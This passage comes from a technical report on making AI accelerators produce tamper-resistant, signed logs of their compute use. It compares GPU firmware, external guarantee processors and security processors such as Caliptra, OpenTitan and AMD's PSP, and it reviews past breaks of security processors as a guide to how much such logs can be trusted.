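SEC2 is closer to the signing key, if Nvidia's patents are right. But Nvidia doesn't document whether SEC2 or the FSP can read the performance counters directly. If either can, new firmware might be enough to produce a signed log on existing chips. Otherwise the security processor would again be blindly signing whatever the GSP sent it.

SEC2 also does other work. Gu and colleagues found that the GSP communicates only with the kernel driver, while SEC2 also accepts work from the CUDA user-mode driver, the library that ordinary GPU programs run on. An owner with administrator rights doesn't need this extra route, but every service SEC2 provides adds code that runs alongside the log's key and could have flaws. The FSP may be a better choice because its best-documented work is at start-up, though its role in attestation is unclear.

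On a new chip, the designer could add a processor that only does logging. This could satisfy all four rules. A fixed counter needs new silicon anyway, so designing the processor alongside it might add little delay.

Petrie and Aarne consider integrated hardware the most secure option because signals that stay inside a chip are hard to alter. Integration would also make it harder to divert chips in the supply chain before the extra processor is added, since the factory would make both as one piece. But the chip maker would have to cooperate, and may not want outsiders to see its designs. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving the processor its own block on the chip, so that the chip maker can publish that block's design and keep the rest secret.

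Adding such hardware to all the leading designs would take an estimated one to four years, and it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier development. If work began at the end of 2026, the new chips would replace older ones in frontier development sometime between late 2030 and late 2034.

Each of the thousands of small blocks in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* could sit right beside the circuits it monitored. But Ansari points out that the blocks are physically exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

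### A guarantee processor outside the chip

A guarantee processor monitors an accelerator, checks claims about its work and signs the results. It can be part of the chip, but much of the interest is in adding one to existing accelerators, inside a tamper-evident enclosure.

The guarantee processor would also reduce reliance on Nvidia. Only Nvidia can sign new firmware for the GSP or SEC2, whereas Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to accept an update only if an agreed number of parties have signed it. Two rival governments could each hold a veto, for example. The processor would be small and open-source, so both governments could study it and compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips. A more cautious version would use three processors from different manufacturers and act on the majority's answer.

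Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to retrofit one:

- A plug-in card could use a spare slot in the server and read the accelerator's memory directly.
- A replacement server-management module would be easy to install and could read the board's power consumption, but it isn't on the main data path, so an owner could more easily feed it false readings.
- A replacement network card could monitor everything the server sends to other servers. Amazon already plans to use its own network cards with Nvidia's 72-GPU racks.

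None of these gives the processor a protected connection to the operation counters. Even direct memory reads pass through components that a sophisticated owner might tamper with, and Nvidia's confidential-computing mode currently blocks such reads by third-party devices. Unless the counting circuit authenticates its own values, an external processor cannot verify the count that the accelerator reports.

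For stronger guarantees, Petrie and Aarne propose an "interlock", a component that all data and instructions must pass through on their way to the accelerator. It could treat the accelerator as a black box, which would make it easier to adapt to new chips, but it would have to keep up with the accelerator's traffic. They put an H100's traffic at about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink (Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs) and 128 gigabytes a second over PCIe. They favour the network card as the easiest place for outsiders to build an interlock, but an interlock there would miss whatever GPUs in the same server or rack exchanged over NVLink.

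An interlock provides a way to combine operation counts from a whole cluster, but it doesn't count operations either. Petrie and Aarne assume that each interlock already has a running count for its own accelerator, perhaps from performance counters, program code or power use.

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 to get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each interlock instead keeps a list with an entry for every chip that contributed, and sends the list along with the data. The receiver keeps the highest figure for each chip. A's list then shows 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. An entry takes about 30 bytes, so a full list for the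 hypothetical cluster would take only 300 kilobytes.

The list also has to account for data from outside, because a developer could stop a run halfway, export the model, and bring it back in as "training data" with no history. Petrie and Aarne suggest recording a hash of incoming data for an auditor to check, or delaying large imports by several months to make this impractical.

They estimate that a third-party project to develop the whole system would cost $10–100 million, and that the system might be deployable within two to four years if it proved easy to integrate with existing hardware.

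### A protected environment on the host CPU

The logging program could also run in a protected virtual machine on the host's CPU. Anyone can write such a program, and an inspector can approve it by its hash. Petrie and Aarne reported in 2025 that two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, were working on similar ways to record AI training. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start and a session key, which then signs any code or data loaded later.

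But the virtual machine can only read GPU counters through the kernel driver and the GSP, so it depends on the GSP's firmware as well as its own operating system, the driver and the CPU's security firmware. Gu and colleagues note that the virtual machine has full privileges to configure the GPU, and that anyone who compromises it effectively undermines the GPU's protection too. Nvidia's policy of disabling the performance counters in confidential-computing mode is another obstacle.

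The GPU can also run when the virtual machine is not running. The owner could log 20 hours of work in the approved environment and then use the same GPU for four hours under ordinary software. The record would be accurate, but it would cover only the work that the owner chose to do in the approved environment.

Nvidia's support for protected GPUs has improved since Petrie and Aarne wrote. The confidential-computing company Super Protocol (2026) lists Blackwell systems that can protect one, two, four or eight GPUs together. It also reports the October 2026 announcement of "Confidential Bare Metal" for existing Grace Blackwell systems, where tenants must build and secure the host operating system and all other software themselves. An inspector would then have even more code to review.

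| | GSP firmware | FSP or SEC2 | Guarantee processor outside the chip | Protected environment on the host CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can it read directly? | Probably every counter | Undocumented | Power and network traffic, possibly memory | Nothing on the GPU |
| Whose word must it take? | That of the management firmware it runs in | The GSP's, unless it has its own connection to the counters | The accelerator's, for operation counts | The GSP's and the driver's |
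| Who can update it? | Nvidia | Nvidia | An agreed group of parties | Whoever builds the software, subject to the inspector's approval |
| How much code must be correct? | All the management firmware | The security firmware, plus the GSP's if it supplies the count | A small open program, plus whatever supplies the count | An operating system, the driver, and CPU and GPU firmware |
| Could deployed chips use it? | Perhaps, after a firmware update | Perhaps, after a firmware update | Perhaps, with added hardware but without a protected count | Yes, but Nvidia turns the counters off |
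| What would satisfy the four rules? | Moving the log to another processor | A read-only link to a fixed counter, and a processor with no other duties | A counter that authenticates its own values | A counter that authenticates its own values |

For a new chip, the small dedicated processor on the die is the best choice. On existing chips, logging in the GSP or SEC2 is probably the only realistic way to get a signed operation count, and it would suit domestic rules better than a treaty between rivals.

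### Can an isolated logger see enough?

A processor that is well protected from the accelerator may have access to very little information about it. If it can read only the operation counter, it will log that chip 4,127 performed 3.46 × 10¹⁹ operations in a day, but not whether the chip was training a model, answering customers' questions or repeating a pointless multiplication. Its log will also omit work on any unit that the counter misses. The GSP is easier to attack, but it can read far more of the chip's state and might detect that something was wrong.

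This lack of information matters little for a rule about total operations, provided the counter covers every unit. The inspector needs more information to work out which operations belonged to which training run, but a different processor can supply it. That processor could have broad read access to the chip and run complicated software, as long as it couldn't change the counter or use the log's key. An attacker who took it over might give the inspector a false description of the work, but the inspector would still get the right total.

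The guarantee processor can also check the descriptions. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer declare each operation, such as the multiplication of two particular matrices, and that the processor recompute a random sample of the results. They would like the processor to be about as powerful as one of the 192 compute units in a Blackwell GPU, so it could repeat roughly 0.5% of the work. This is enough to catch widespread lying. If 5% of the declarations were false, 100 random checks would have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one. The declarations would total about 10 kilobytes a second per chip, or 26 gigabytes over the 30-day run.

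Random checks can't find work that the developer never declared, so a developer who wants a lower total would leave some out. If the isolated counter shows 5% more operations than the declarations add up to, the inspector knows that some work wasn't declared.

A third source of evidence would be a record of the instructions that the GPU executed. *WarpGuard* (2026) describes a proof of concept that traces a program's path through its code on both the CPU and the GPU. Nvidia GPUs have no publicly available hardware tracing, so the prototype adds tracing code to the running program, which slows it down considerably. The paper proposes that future GPUs include a circuit that hashes the trace as the program runs and sends only the combined hash to a verifier. This circuit could have the same kind of one-way connection as a usage counter, which would let an isolated processor learn more about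 what the GPU ran without giving the GPU a way to interfere with that processor.

### What has anyone built?

Prototypes of guarantee processors have so far been outside the accelerator chip. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) announced a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts, with open-source hardware and software, for less than $5,000 a unit, most of which was the cost of the AI processor. They intended it as a starting point for other researchers and didn't expect it to meet all their security requirements. According to Petrie and Aarne, a prototype using high-resolution power measurements also existed by 2025. Power readings are hard to falsify without altering the hardware, but they give an estimate of the work rather than a count.

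Nobody appears to have demonstrated the minimal reading path on a data-centre GPU. Outsiders can't install their own firmware on the GSP or SEC2, and they can't add a circuit to a finished chip. They could test the idea on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. O'Gara and colleagues recommend FPGAs for testing tamper protection when chip makers won't cooperate. A small open-source accelerator on an FPGA, with a fixed counter and a separate logging processor, would let researchers attack the design before anyone paid to build it into a chip.

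## Could Caliptra, OpenTitan, the AMD PSP or Pluton do the logging?

A designer who wants a dedicated logging processor could start from an existing security processor, which already holds a chip's secret keys and attests to its firmware. Caliptra and OpenTitan are open-source designs, while AMD's Platform Security Processor (PSP) and Microsoft's Pluton are proprietary. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues recommend the two open-source designs for guarantee processors.

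None of the four was designed for metering, so we can only infer how they would handle a usage log from what they do now. A logger needs a way to read the accelerator's counters, room for its code, a key that can sign log entries, and isolation from other code on the same processor.

### Caliptra measures firmware, not work

Microsoft founded Caliptra in 2022 with AMD, Google and Nvidia. It is a small block for data-centre chips such as CPUs, GPUs and storage controllers. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the main specification, calls it a "root of trust for measurement", meaning it collects hashes of firmware and settings from the chip around it and signs them.

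In Caliptra's simpler configuration, Caliptra and the rest of the chip both start at power-on. Caliptra checks and runs its own firmware, but it relies on the rest of the chip to hash the other firmware. Each piece of that firmware hashes the next piece and deposits the hash with Caliptra before starting that piece. Caliptra has room for only eight of these hashes until its own firmware is running. A chip that exceeds this limit must disable attestation until the next cold reset.

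Caliptra can't check whether the hashes it receives are correct. The specification's list of threats includes the case where the surrounding chip "sends manipulated measurements to Caliptra", and its mitigation entry is blank. If the management firmware sent operation counts the same way, Caliptra would sign them without being able to check them.

Caliptra's key handling is better suited to metering. The device secret is stored encrypted in fuses. At a cold start, the hardware decrypts the secret, derives the identity key from it and then clears it. Firmware can use the resulting private keys but cannot read them. Caliptra derives its later keys with DICE.

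Caliptra can also accept new secret material after it leaves the factory. It has two 16-byte fuse slots for this. A new value changes the keys below the factory identity, so someone who had copied the factory secret couldn't derive the new keys. The specification recommends that the chip mix the supplied value with its own random number, so the owner wouldn't know the result either. But a thief with the factory secret could register a forged key during enrolment, so an inspector would want to be present when each chip was enrolled.

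### Approving firmware and tracing updates

Both the chip maker and the owner sign Caliptra's firmware. The owner is typically a cloud company that wants some control over what runs on its machines. In a metering scheme, the inspector could hold the owner's signing key instead, so the manufacturer would need the inspector's signature for every firmware update. The chip can store a hash of that key in fuses, and Caliptra's certificates show which key is in use.

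Caliptra also uses fuses to block older firmware, with a version counter that must be able to count to at least 64. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor might have to install an update about every three months. That would be 12 updates in a three-year life, well within the counter's range. Another fuse can turn the protection off, even after the chip leaves the factory, but its state affects a hash in the certificate, so an inspector could detect the change.

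An owner might also pass an inspection with approved firmware, switch to a flawed version, and switch back before the next inspection. Caliptra can update its firmware without a restart, so it records both the current version and a cumulative hash of all the versions since the last cold start. If the chip went from version A to B and back to A, the cumulative hash would be

H(H(H(0, A), B), A),

where A and B stand for the hashes of the two versions. A chip that had run only A since starting would have H(0, A). The owner can supply the list of updates, because the inspector can recalculate the hash from it and a false list would give the wrong answer. Caliptra also keeps histories for the chip's other firmware.

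A cold start clears these records, and the owner can force one by cutting the power. A chain of daily log entries in Caliptra's spare hash registers would have the same weakness. A metering scheme would therefore have to add a count of cold starts that survives a power cut.

### What Caliptra 2.x adds

Version 2 adds two features that bring Caliptra much closer to being able to read the counters. One is a direct memory access (DMA) engine that lets it read and write at other addresses on the chip. The other is an optional subsystem with a second processor, the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), which runs the chip maker's own firmware and manages start-up, resets and updates for the rest of the chip.

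According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025), the DMA engine moves at most 256 bytes in one transaction, so it would need 38 transactions to fetch the 9.5 kilobytes of readings from the usage counter sketched earlier. The engine reads four bytes at a time, so it needs two reads for each eight-byte register, and the register could change between them. This is another reason for the hardware to copy all the registers at the same instant.

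The MCU is the more obvious place for a meter. It connects directly to the chip's internal bus, and the designer can give it between 4 kilobytes and 2 megabytes of working memory, enough for the readings and probably for a small logging program. Hardware labels each of its bus requests with an identifier that its firmware can't alter, so the counter block could be wired to accept requests only from the MCU. The MCU also programs fuses after the chip is deployed, and could keep a rough total by burning one each time the chip completes the equivalent of a day's work at peak speed.

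Version 2 of Caliptra added a user mode to its processor core, an open RISC-V design named VeeR EL2. Antmicro's *Extending the VeeR EL2 RISC-V CPU core with User mode* (2024) explains that code in this mode can't change the memory-protection settings or the processor's control registers. The MCU also has a user mode. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* describes firmware built on Tock, an operating system that uses this mode to separate applications from the kernel. Chip makers write their own applications and drivers for it, so a chip maker could write a meter.

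### How the MCU could sign a log entry

The MCU has no cryptographic circuits and depends on Caliptra for signatures. A daily log entry for chip 4,127 might be produced like this:

1. At start-up, Caliptra checks the MCU's firmware, including the logging application, and loads it.
2. The host leaves the inspector's nonce in a mailbox.
3. A driver on the MCU reads the counters and passes the values to the logging application.
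4. The application adds the nonce, a sequence number and the chip's identifier, and computes a 48-byte hash of the entry.
5. Caliptra signs the hash, and the host collects the entry with its signature and certificates.

Caliptra receives only the hash in the last step, so this is blind signing again. The specification describes Caliptra as a "signing oracle" for other parts of the chip. An attacker who took over the MCU's kernel could change the reading before it is hashed and still get a valid signature.

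Other processors on the chip may be able to forge log entries without taking over the MCU. CHIPS Alliance's *External Mailbox (MCI Mailbox) Commands Spec* includes commands that request a signature on any hash. If these commands used the same key as the log, any processor with access to the mailbox could get a forged entry signed. Caliptra would therefore have to sign log entries with a separate key that only the logger can use.

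Caliptra can create keys for its callers but, according to CHIPS Alliance, doesn't store them. It returns each key encrypted, and the caller passes the encrypted key back when it needs a signature. An attacker who controlled the MCU couldn't read the log key but could keep using it.

The MCU also performs many other tasks. CHIPS Alliance's software kit covers firmware updates, attestation, secure debugging and several communication protocols. The chip maker's drivers run with the kernel's privileges, so Tock would protect the meter from a faulty application but not from a faulty kernel driver.

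Caliptra's core could avoid blind signing by fetching the readings itself through its DMA engine and assembling the entry. This would require new firmware, but the project intends chip makers to adopt its core code without changes. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a set of project slides, the four founding companies decide major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, so at least three would have to support adding a meter to the standard firmware. A chip maker could modify the open-source code on its own, but might lose the right to call the result Caliptra.

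### Who uses Caliptra?

The slides list GPUs among Caliptra's targets but don't name any accelerator that contains it. Nvidia and AMD make the most obvious candidates and, as founders of the project, are well placed to adopt it. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* website lists other participants, including Marvell, Nuvoton and ASPEED. But taking part in the project doesn't show that a company ships Caliptra in its chips, or that a particular GPU contains it.

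Axiado does describe a specific integration, in which its server-control chip uses Caliptra to check and attest to firmware. That chip manages a server and isn't an AI accelerator, so a meter on it would still need the GPU to report its own count.

The features that would help most with metering are recent. CHIPS Alliance (2025) released the hardware source code for version 2.1 in October 2025, and chip makers normally need years to turn source code into a finished chip. The project is still active, and CHIPS Alliance (2026) listed sessions on device identity, design verification and attestation for the Open Compute Project's October 2026 summit.

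### Security reviews and side channels

NCC Group (2023), a security consultancy, tested Caliptra's open-source code. The reviewers consulted the hardware design where they needed it to understand the code, but it wasn't formally in scope. Version 1.0 came out in February 2024, so the review predates the MCU and the other additions in version 2.

According to the 2025 slides, Caliptra's hardware design, ROM and firmware have been audited under OCP SAFE, the Open Compute Project's review programme, while an audit of the MCU software was still planned. Caspia Technologies (2026), a security-verification company, later disclosed some details of its Caliptra audit in a press release for its product. An inspector would want a full report on the MCU software before relying on it, and a separate review of anything a chip maker had added.

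Version 2.1 also includes Adams Bridge 2.0, a circuit for signatures and key exchange that should withstand future quantum computers. CHIPS Alliance says the circuit has countermeasures against side-channel attacks, which might otherwise recover a key from variations in power consumption or timing, but the release announcement includes no test results. An inspector would need to know how many measurements an attacker could make without learning anything useful about the key.

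The specification assumes that Caliptra will occupy less than a square millimetre of a large chip, so other circuits will help hide its signals from all but very capable attackers. But when Caliptra is used for metering, the accelerator's owner can leave most of the chip idle while Caliptra signs log entries, which would remove much of that noise. The owner can also request signatures repeatedly unless the firmware sets a limit.

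Requiring both a conventional and a post-quantum signature on each entry would help if someone broke only one of the two algorithms or extracted only one key, but it would do little if the owner extracted an earlier secret from which both keys could be derived.

### OpenTitan as a general security processor

OpenTitan is closer to a small self-contained computer. Google started the project, and lowRISC, a British non-profit, hosts it. OpenTitan's hardware designs and much of its software are public. It comes as a discrete chip, Earl Grey, and as a version for integration into larger chips.

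The first Earl Grey chip has ample memory for a meter. OpenTitan lists two 512-kilobyte banks of flash memory, 128 kilobytes of main working memory and a 32-kilobyte boot ROM. If each daily entry took 128 bytes, three years of entries would fill about 140 kilobytes, or 13% of the flash. The chip also has a timer that keeps running in low-power states, although it would stop if the owner cut the power completely.

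OpenTitan's boot ROM checks a first stage of firmware from the chip maker, which checks software signed by the current owner. As with Caliptra, an inspector would need to hold the owner's key or share control of it. Otherwise the owner could replace the logging program. Attestation would reveal the change, but the chip would no longer be keeping a trustworthy log.

The discrete OpenTitan chip could store and sign a log, but it cannot directly read the counters inside a GPU. The integrated version has a better chance of doing the logging. OpenTitan's *Mailbox Technical Specification* describes a mailbox through which the surrounding chip can request security services without either side needing direct access to the other's memory. This protects OpenTitan from the accelerator, but OpenTitan could still log a false total sent through the mailbox.

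OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* describes a way around this, using a DMA controller that works with the mailbox and can handle data outside OpenTitan. It lists "SoC security monitoring / book-keeping services" among the possible uses, which is the closest any of these designs comes to metering. If OpenTitan's firmware chose fixed counter addresses and the hardware blocked writes to them, OpenTitan could fetch the readings itself. The chip maker would have to provide the connection to the counters.

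The second Earl Grey can also separate logging code from other code more finely. It has machine and user modes, memory protection with 16 entries, and CHERIoT, a processor extension that attaches permissions to pointers (the addresses a program uses to find data in memory). OpenTitan's *CHERIoT Memory Subsystem Technical Specification* describes 65-bit "capabilities", each with a 32-bit pointer, 32 bits of limits and other information, and one bit that shows whether the capability is valid.

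A bug in the mailbox code might let the owner send too much data. On an ordinary processor, the excess could overwrite the logger's stored total. With CHERIoT, the hardware would block the write unless the mailbox code had a valid capability for that memory. The logger would still have to avoid giving the mailbox code such a capability, and an error in the logger could produce a false entry. This protection is in the discrete chip, so a designer who wanted it inside an accelerator would have to check that the integrated version supported it.

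Nuvoton manufactures OpenTitan's discrete chip, Earl Grey, so OpenTitan is a more mature choice than a new processor. An accelerator maker would still have to integrate the design, connect it to the counters and have the whole system reviewed, because a review of Earl Grey alone wouldn't cover the DMA connection or the counter circuit.

### The AMD PSP

The AMD PSP, which AMD now calls the AMD Secure Processor, has the practical advantage of being widely deployed already. It is an Arm-based processor inside AMD's CPUs that starts before the main cores, checks early firmware and manages the keys for protected virtual machines. AMD signs the PSP's firmware and has published source code for the part that supports these virtual machines, but outsiders can't inspect the whole design as they can with Caliptra or OpenTitan.

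AMD's GPUs have a PSP too. The open-source Linux driver loads firmware through it and starts small AMD-signed applications on it. AMD could perhaps write another application to log operations, and this might work on accelerators already in data centres. AMD has not publicly documented whether the PSP can read the relevant counters directly. If another microcontroller on the GPU had to supply the count, the PSP would be blindly signing that count, which is the same problem as with SEC2 on Nvidia's GPUs.

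The PSP in a server CPU can already sign the hash of a log entry, because a protected virtual machine can include 64 bytes of its own data when it requests an attestation report. The signature would show which virtual machine supplied the hash, but the PSP wouldn't have checked the number in the entry.

AMD also documents commands for launching a software environment and recording its hash. These commands identify the software but don't measure the work an accelerator performs. To use the PSP for metering, AMD would have to add a command that reads a protected counter and signs the result with a key reserved for log entries. An inspector would also have to trust AMD to sign only approved updates. Past breaks of the PSP are another reason for doubt, particularly where the flaw was in code that AMD couldn't replace.

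### Pluton

Pluton is the least suitable of the four. Microsoft developed it from security technology in the Xbox and its Azure Sphere devices, and AMD, Intel and Qualcomm have built it into PC processors. It mainly protects Windows credentials and encryption keys, including from attackers who tap the connection between a CPU and a separate security chip.

Microsoft supplies Pluton's firmware and can update it through Windows Update. This helps with security fixes on PCs, but a foreign inspector would also have to trust Microsoft. The hardware is closed, and Microsoft publishes little about the memory available for extra programs or how Pluton keeps its functions separate.

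Pluton can hold keys and sign data, so Microsoft could presumably add a service that signs log entries. But Pluton is built into PC processors, which have no protected path to the counters in a data-centre accelerator. Moving Pluton into the accelerator would require a new chip, and its designer could then choose an open processor instead.

### Which design fits best?

For a new accelerator, the best arrangement is probably the small logging processor described earlier, with Caliptra supplying its identity and signatures. The logger would have its own identifier on the chip's internal bus, and Caliptra would accept requests to use the log key only from that identifier. Caliptra would still sign a hash it couldn't interpret, but only a processor dedicated to logging could request the signature. An integrated OpenTitan could do all of this in a single block if the designer gave it direct access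 to the counter and few other duties.

The PSP in AMD's GPUs is the most realistic of the four candidates on existing hardware, provided AMD can give it access to the counters. The last four rows of the table are inferences.

| | Caliptra core | Caliptra's MCU | OpenTitan | AMD PSP | Pluton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Identity and firmware hashes | Managing the rest of the chip | General security services | Secure start-up and protected virtual machines | Protecting keys on PCs |
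| Who signs the firmware? | Chip maker and owner | Chip maker; Caliptra checks it | Chip maker, then owner | AMD | Microsoft |
| What is open to inspection? | Hardware design and firmware | Hardware design and reference software | Hardware design and much of the software | Part of the firmware | Little |
| Where is it in use? | Axiado's server-control chip, for example | Version 2.x designs | Nuvoton's discrete chip | AMD CPUs and GPUs | PC processors |
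| Path to the counters | DMA, with new firmware | Internal bus | DMA, in an integrated version | Unknown; perhaps through other GPU firmware | None on an accelerator |
| Room for logging code | If the project or chip maker adds it | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, as an AMD-signed application | Unknown |
| Key for log entries | Yes, with new firmware | Through Caliptra | Yes, with new firmware | If AMD adds one | If Microsoft adds one |
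| Separation from other code | User mode and memory protection | Tock and memory protection | Memory protection; CHERIoT on the newer discrete chip | Undocumented for this use | Undocumented for this use |

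## How often have security processors been broken, and could the flaws be repaired?

Caliptra, OpenTitan's chips and the security processors in Nvidia's newest GPUs are too recent to have much of a track record against attacks. Researchers have broken several of the best-known older processors that did similar jobs in PCs, servers and games consoles.

A manufacturer can replace flawed firmware but not a flawed boot ROM. For a usage log, replacing the firmware is only part of the repair. Companies normally want the patch when they learn their PCs are vulnerable, but an owner who is falsifying a log would rather keep the flawed firmware, and may already have copied a key that still works after the update.

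### Intel's Management Engine

The Management Engine is a small processor in Intel's chipsets that starts before the operating system and holds keys for attestation. Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy of the security company Positive Technologies (2017) showed that an attacker with local access could run unsigned code on it in many chips shipped since 2015. They exploited a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes more data than it has set aside space for.

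Intel then reviewed the firmware and found more flaws. According to Intel (2017), an attacker could impersonate the engine, which undermines attestation, and run code that the operating system couldn't see. Exploiting most of the flaws required local or physical access, but someone with remote administrator rights could potentially exploit one of them over a network. Intel repaired the engine with new firmware, and affected machines also needed new keys. Intel planned no update for the oldest versions because it no longer supported them.

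Intel received the details on 26 July 2017 and released the fix on 20 November, according to Positive Technologies. The hypothetical cluster could complete three 30-day training runs in those 117 days. Researchers and manufacturers usually keep a flaw secret until a patch is ready. In a metering scheme, that secrecy would leave two rival governments relying on logs that the manufacturer knew someone could forge, but telling both governments immediately would also inform a possible attacker.

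The second Intel case, CVE-2019-0090, was in the boot ROM. Intel (2020) explains that the hardware started with a memory protection switched off, and the boot ROM took a few hundred microseconds to switch it on. During that time, another component on the chip could read or change the boot ROM's working memory. An attacker might use this to take control of the boot ROM, obtain the attestation keys and load other firmware.

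Intel's paper also lists how the flaw could affect each of the engine's functions. On servers, one function is to manage power and report telemetry, and Intel judges that this telemetry can no longer be trusted. An inspector would have to conclude the same about a usage log from a processor with the same flaw.

Intel corrected the hardware in later chips so that the protection is on from the start. For chips it had already sold, Intel released firmware that blocks the known ways of reaching the gap. It does not claim that this fix works against owners who physically reinstall firmware with the 2017 flaws, which could reopen the gap. Only four of the eight affected chip families had hardware that could prevent such a reinstall, and in three of those the computer manufacturer had to enable it during production.

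Positive Technologies' *Unfixable vulnerability in Intel chipsets threatens users and content rightsholders* warns that an attacker could extract a master key called the chipset key, with no way for anyone to detect the theft, and then forge attestation. But Intel points out that the researchers used a machine whose manufacturer hadn't completed the final security steps of production.

The researchers saw one remaining obstacle. *Intel x86 Root of Trust*, a post by jake (2020) on the Linux news site LWN, quotes them as saying that the stored chipset key is encrypted with a second key, which an attacker would still have to extract. But Intel used the same second key for a whole generation of chipsets, so anyone who extracted it from one machine would have it for every other machine with that generation of chipset.

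### AMD's Platform Security Processor

On 12 March 2018 the Israeli company CTS Labs told AMD of 13 flaws in its processors and chipsets, and announced them publicly the next day. CTS had paid the consultancy Trail of Bits to check its work. Trail of Bits' *"AMD Flaws" Technical Summary* (2018) confirms that the demonstration code worked. Each attack needed administrator rights but no physical access. An attacker could run code on the PSP, keep it there when the operating system was reinstalled, and block or infect later firmware updates. A patch might therefore never reach a machine that an attacker already controlled.

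Trail of Bits attributed the vulnerabilities to simple programming flaws, unclear security boundaries and insufficient testing. AMD confirmed them and promised firmware fixes within weeks, according to AnandTech's *AMD Confirms CTS-Labs Exploits*. CTS-Labs replied that several of the fixes would probably take months.

The following year, Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019) showed in *Insecure Until Proven Updated* that a patch alone can fail to protect a processor. They studied the PSP in AMD's first generation of Epyc server processors, where it manages SEV, the predecessor of the SEV-SNP protection for virtual machines. AMD had already fixed the flaw they used, but the processor accepted any firmware that AMD had ever signed. They therefore reinstalled a flawed version and extracted the attestation keys from three processors.

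These keys came only from a secret in each processor's fuses:

attestation key = KDF(chip secret).

The formula didn't include the firmware version, so an update left the key unchanged. An attacker could extract it once, install the latest firmware, and keep signing as a genuine processor for as long as AMD's certificate remained valid. The signing didn't have to happen on an AMD machine. Buhren and colleagues suggest that a dishonest cloud provider might charge for SEV but leave it off to save money, since SEV prevents customers' virtual machines from sharing identical blocks of memory.

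AMD could have changed the key that the processors use to check firmware, which would have made them reject the old versions. Buhren and colleagues looked at ten firmware images from five motherboard manufacturers and found no sign that AMD had done this. Changing the key also would not have invalidated attestation keys that someone had already taken.

They proposed deriving the key in stages instead:

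S₁ = KDF(version of the PSP's operating system, chip secret)

S₂ = KDF(version of the SEV firmware, S₁)

attestation key = KDF(S₂).

This resembles DICE but uses version numbers instead of hashes. A patched version gets a new key, and a customer can refuse the old one. AMD later adopted version-dependent attestation keys in SEV-SNP.

### Nvidia's Tegra and Falcon, and the Xbox One

Nvidia has had a boot ROM flaw of its own. The Nintendo Switch uses the Tegra X1, one of Nvidia's chips that combine a CPU and a GPU for small devices. In April 2018 the security researcher Katherine Temkin disclosed a buffer overflow in the code that lets a computer repair the device through its USB port (CVE-2018-6242). Anyone who could connect a cable could run their own code at the earliest stage of start-up. Nvidia had included a way to patch the boot ROM with fuses, but manufacturers lock it when a device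 leaves the factory. Nintendo could therefore fix new consoles but not the millions it had already sold.

The Tegra X1 also contains a Falcon, one of a family of microcontrollers that Nvidia used widely in its GPUs before it began moving to the newer RISC-V design. By 2021, researchers working on the Switch had broken the Falcon's protected mode through errors in code that Nvidia had signed, and extracted secret keys. This break is more relevant to GPUs than the Tegra flaw, because Falcons performed security tasks in them too. It is weaker evidence about the H100, which has different firmware and processors.

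Microsoft's Xbox One took much longer to break. Its security processor is also called a Platform Security Processor and sits in a custom AMD chip, but Microsoft designed the boot ROM. The conference abstract for *Hacking the Xbox One* (RE//verse, 2026) describes a design that let Microsoft replace every layer of software above the boot ROM. The keys changed between versions, so breaking one version didn't let an attacker decrypt or run the next.

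The Xbox One's boot ROM contained only about 19 kilobytes of code, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, and Microsoft had designed it to resist attackers with physical access to the console. Pure Xbox (2026) reports that Microsoft engineer Tony Chen explained the defences in a public talk in 2019. They went unbroken for more than six years after that.

Markus Gaasedelen finally broke the Xbox One's boot ROM in 2026 by disturbing the chip's voltage. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) quotes a report that the attack lets unsigned code run at every level and can't be patched. Kotaku reports that it works only on the original model, released on 22 November 2013.

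| Case | Kind of flaw | Access needed | What the attacker gained | Release to disclosure | Could a patch fix shipped devices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Management Engine firmware, 2017 | Buffer overflows and errors in privilege checks | Mostly local or physical | Own code on the engine; false attestation | About 2 years, for chips from 2015 | Yes, with new keys; the oldest versions got no update |
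| Intel boot ROM, CVE-2019-0090 | Memory protection off at reset | Control of another component on the chip, or physical | Control of the boot ROM; possibly attestation keys | About 4 years, for chips from 2015 | Partly: firmware blocks the known routes |
| AMD PSP firmware, 2018 | Programming errors | Administrator rights | Own code on the PSP | About 1 year | Yes, but first-generation Epyc still accepted old versions |
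| AMD SEV attestation, 2019 | No rollback protection; keys independent of version | Firmware update rights or physical, once | Attestation keys | About 2 years | No |
| Nvidia Tegra X1 boot ROM, CVE-2018-6242 | Buffer overflow | USB port | Own code from the start of boot | About 3 years | No |
| Nvidia Falcon in the Tegra X1 | Errors in signed code | Control of the device's other software | Own code in the protected mode; secret keys | Up to 6 years | Probably not completely |
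| Xbox One boot ROM, 2026 | Vulnerability to voltage faults | Physical, with special equipment | Own code at every level; decryption | Over 12 years | No |

### Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate limiter

The nearest precedent for metering is a limit that Nvidia put on its gaming GPUs. In early 2021 people were buying these cards in bulk to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, and gamers couldn't get them. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the new RTX 3060 would mine at half speed, a feature Nvidia later called Lite Hash Rate. Owners then had a direct financial reason to defeat a limit set in the GPU's software and firmware.

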